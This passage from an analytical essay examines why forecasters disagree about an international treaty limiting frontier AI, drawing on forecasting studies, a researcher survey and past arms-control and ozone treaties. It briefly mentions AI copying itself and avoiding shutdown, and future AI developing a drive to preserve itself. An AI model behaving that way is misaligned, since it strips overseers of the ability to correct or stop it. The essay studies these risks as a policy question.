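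Doubts about verification should not lower every estimate equally, though, because states sign treaties they can't verify. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it, yet more than a hundred states had joined by the end of the Cold War. A forecaster who thinks verification is impossible should put the probability of CFR's treaty near zero, because that treaty must include verification or enforcement. The same forecaster could still give a fair chance to the Metaculus event, a US–China agreement to limit frontier AI, unless its resolution criteria require inspections. No survey has asked respondents how far their answer depends on verification.

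### National rules and company restraint

Some LEAP panellists expected government restrictions to come late because companies were already choosing to hold back dangerous models, and the same reasoning can apply to treaties. When a country passes its own rule, forecasters who see domestic action as a substitute for a treaty will lower their estimates of an international limit, and those who see it as a first step will raise them.

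The history of ozone regulation favours the second view. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays that used chlorofluorocarbons, which were damaging the ozone layer. American producers fought further national rules for years, but in 1986 they backed international limits, partly because they expected regulation at home and did not want foreign competitors to escape it. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987.

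AI companies could come to the same conclusion, and some of their staff have. In the summer of 2026, staff at frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support "an international effort" to develop the tools for pacing frontier development, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. The signatories work at the companies that would have to exercise voluntary restraint, and they evidently don't think it is enough.

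The comparison is imperfect because a company that stops training more capable models has no equivalent substitute to sell. By 1986 the chemical producers were developing substitutes that they could sell under a treaty, and the largest producers stood to profit from it. National control over AI may also give a government a say over who gets the best models and when, which it doesn't want to bargain away.

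LEAP's published forecasts don't show whether its panellists see national restrictions as a substitute for a treaty or a step towards one.

### Why people disagree about the danger itself

Several of these assumptions depend on how dangerous people think AI is, and two studies have looked at why people disagree about that. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk work together for eight weeks. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all specialists, referred by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in effective altruism. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

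The sceptics and the concerned group hardly changed each other's estimates of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The question defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

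Different expectations about the near future also explain little of the gap between high and low estimates. The organisers looked for cruxes, questions due for an answer by 2030 that would most change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They calculated that knowing the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average. This makes it less likely that a few more years of evidence will bring forecasters together, although the sceptics said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The study was finished three years before the incidents of summer 2026.

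Despite their different headline numbers, the groups gave similar answers to some questions. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. They disagreed much more about how soon AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

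They also disagreed about how well society would respond to the danger, which is the disagreement most relevant to international limits. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Their estimates of the danger, like those of the AI safety leaders, evidently depended partly on what they expected governments to do. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask either group how likely a treaty was, so we don't know whether the people most afraid of AI were more or less hopeful about limits on it.

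Field surveyed beliefs about the technology itself. He emailed 1,090 people with a background in AI and got 111 replies, two-thirds from academics and about a tenth from safety researchers. The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that people can always switch off a misbehaving system and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Others saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Safety researchers' average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

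Respondents in the "tool" cluster also knew less about safety research. Of the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like resources and self-preservation. Field suggests that better communication might therefore change minds, but these are correlations, and people who already think the danger is real have more reason to read about it. The estimates of differences between professions are rough, because the response rate was 10% and the sample included only about ten safety researchers.

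If beliefs about treaties cluster in the same way, forecasters who disagree will usually differ on more than one step of the calculation. A person who thinks of AI as a tool may expect little harm, see no danger common to Washington and Beijing, and consider national rules sufficient. That is how two people end up at 9% and 0.9%. But someone with a low estimate of the risk may still support limits. One of the sceptics in the 2023 study argued that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

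### How much weight to give past treaties

The sceptics in that study tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. A forecaster with those habits will look at how long states have taken to agree on other dangerous technologies. The record is more mixed than its reputation:

| Treaty | Signed | In force | Time between |
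|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | February 1922 | August 1923 | 18 months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | August 1963 | October 1963 | 2 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 1968 | March 1970 | 20 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | April 1972 | March 1975 | 35 months |
| Montreal Protocol | September 1987 | January 1989 | 15 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | April 1997 | 51 months |
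| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | September 1996 | Not in force | Over 30 years so far |

An AI treaty signed at the start of 2031 could take as long to enter into force as the chemical weapons treaty did and still be in force in spring 2035. The main obstacle is therefore usually getting a treaty signed, rather than ratified. Governments had been discussing a nuclear test ban since the 1950s, but the final talks on the partial ban took under two weeks in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Forecasters who give great weight to the earlier years of failure will give lower estimates for AI than those who give it to the quick final talks, especially if those in the second group expect a crisis.

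The table makes diplomacy look more successful than it has been, because it includes only treaties that states signed. A fair count would include talks that produced nothing, such as the thirteen years spent so far on autonomous weapons. Forecasters would also have to decide which treaties a limit on AI resembles. Finke compares it both to the nuclear and biological treaties, because the danger may extend to human extinction, and to environmental ones, because restraint may mean giving up a great deal of economic growth. These comparisons are hard to combine in a forecast. States gave up biological weapons partly because their generals saw little use for them, whereas governments and companies expect frontier AI to be extremely useful.

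The best argument against relying on the record of past agreements is that AI may advance too quickly for negotiations to take their usual time, and that governments under enough pressure have moved fast before. Rapid AI progress can also work against a treaty, since a compute cap that takes four years to negotiate may no longer restrain anything. None of the surveys asked which past agreements respondents had in mind.
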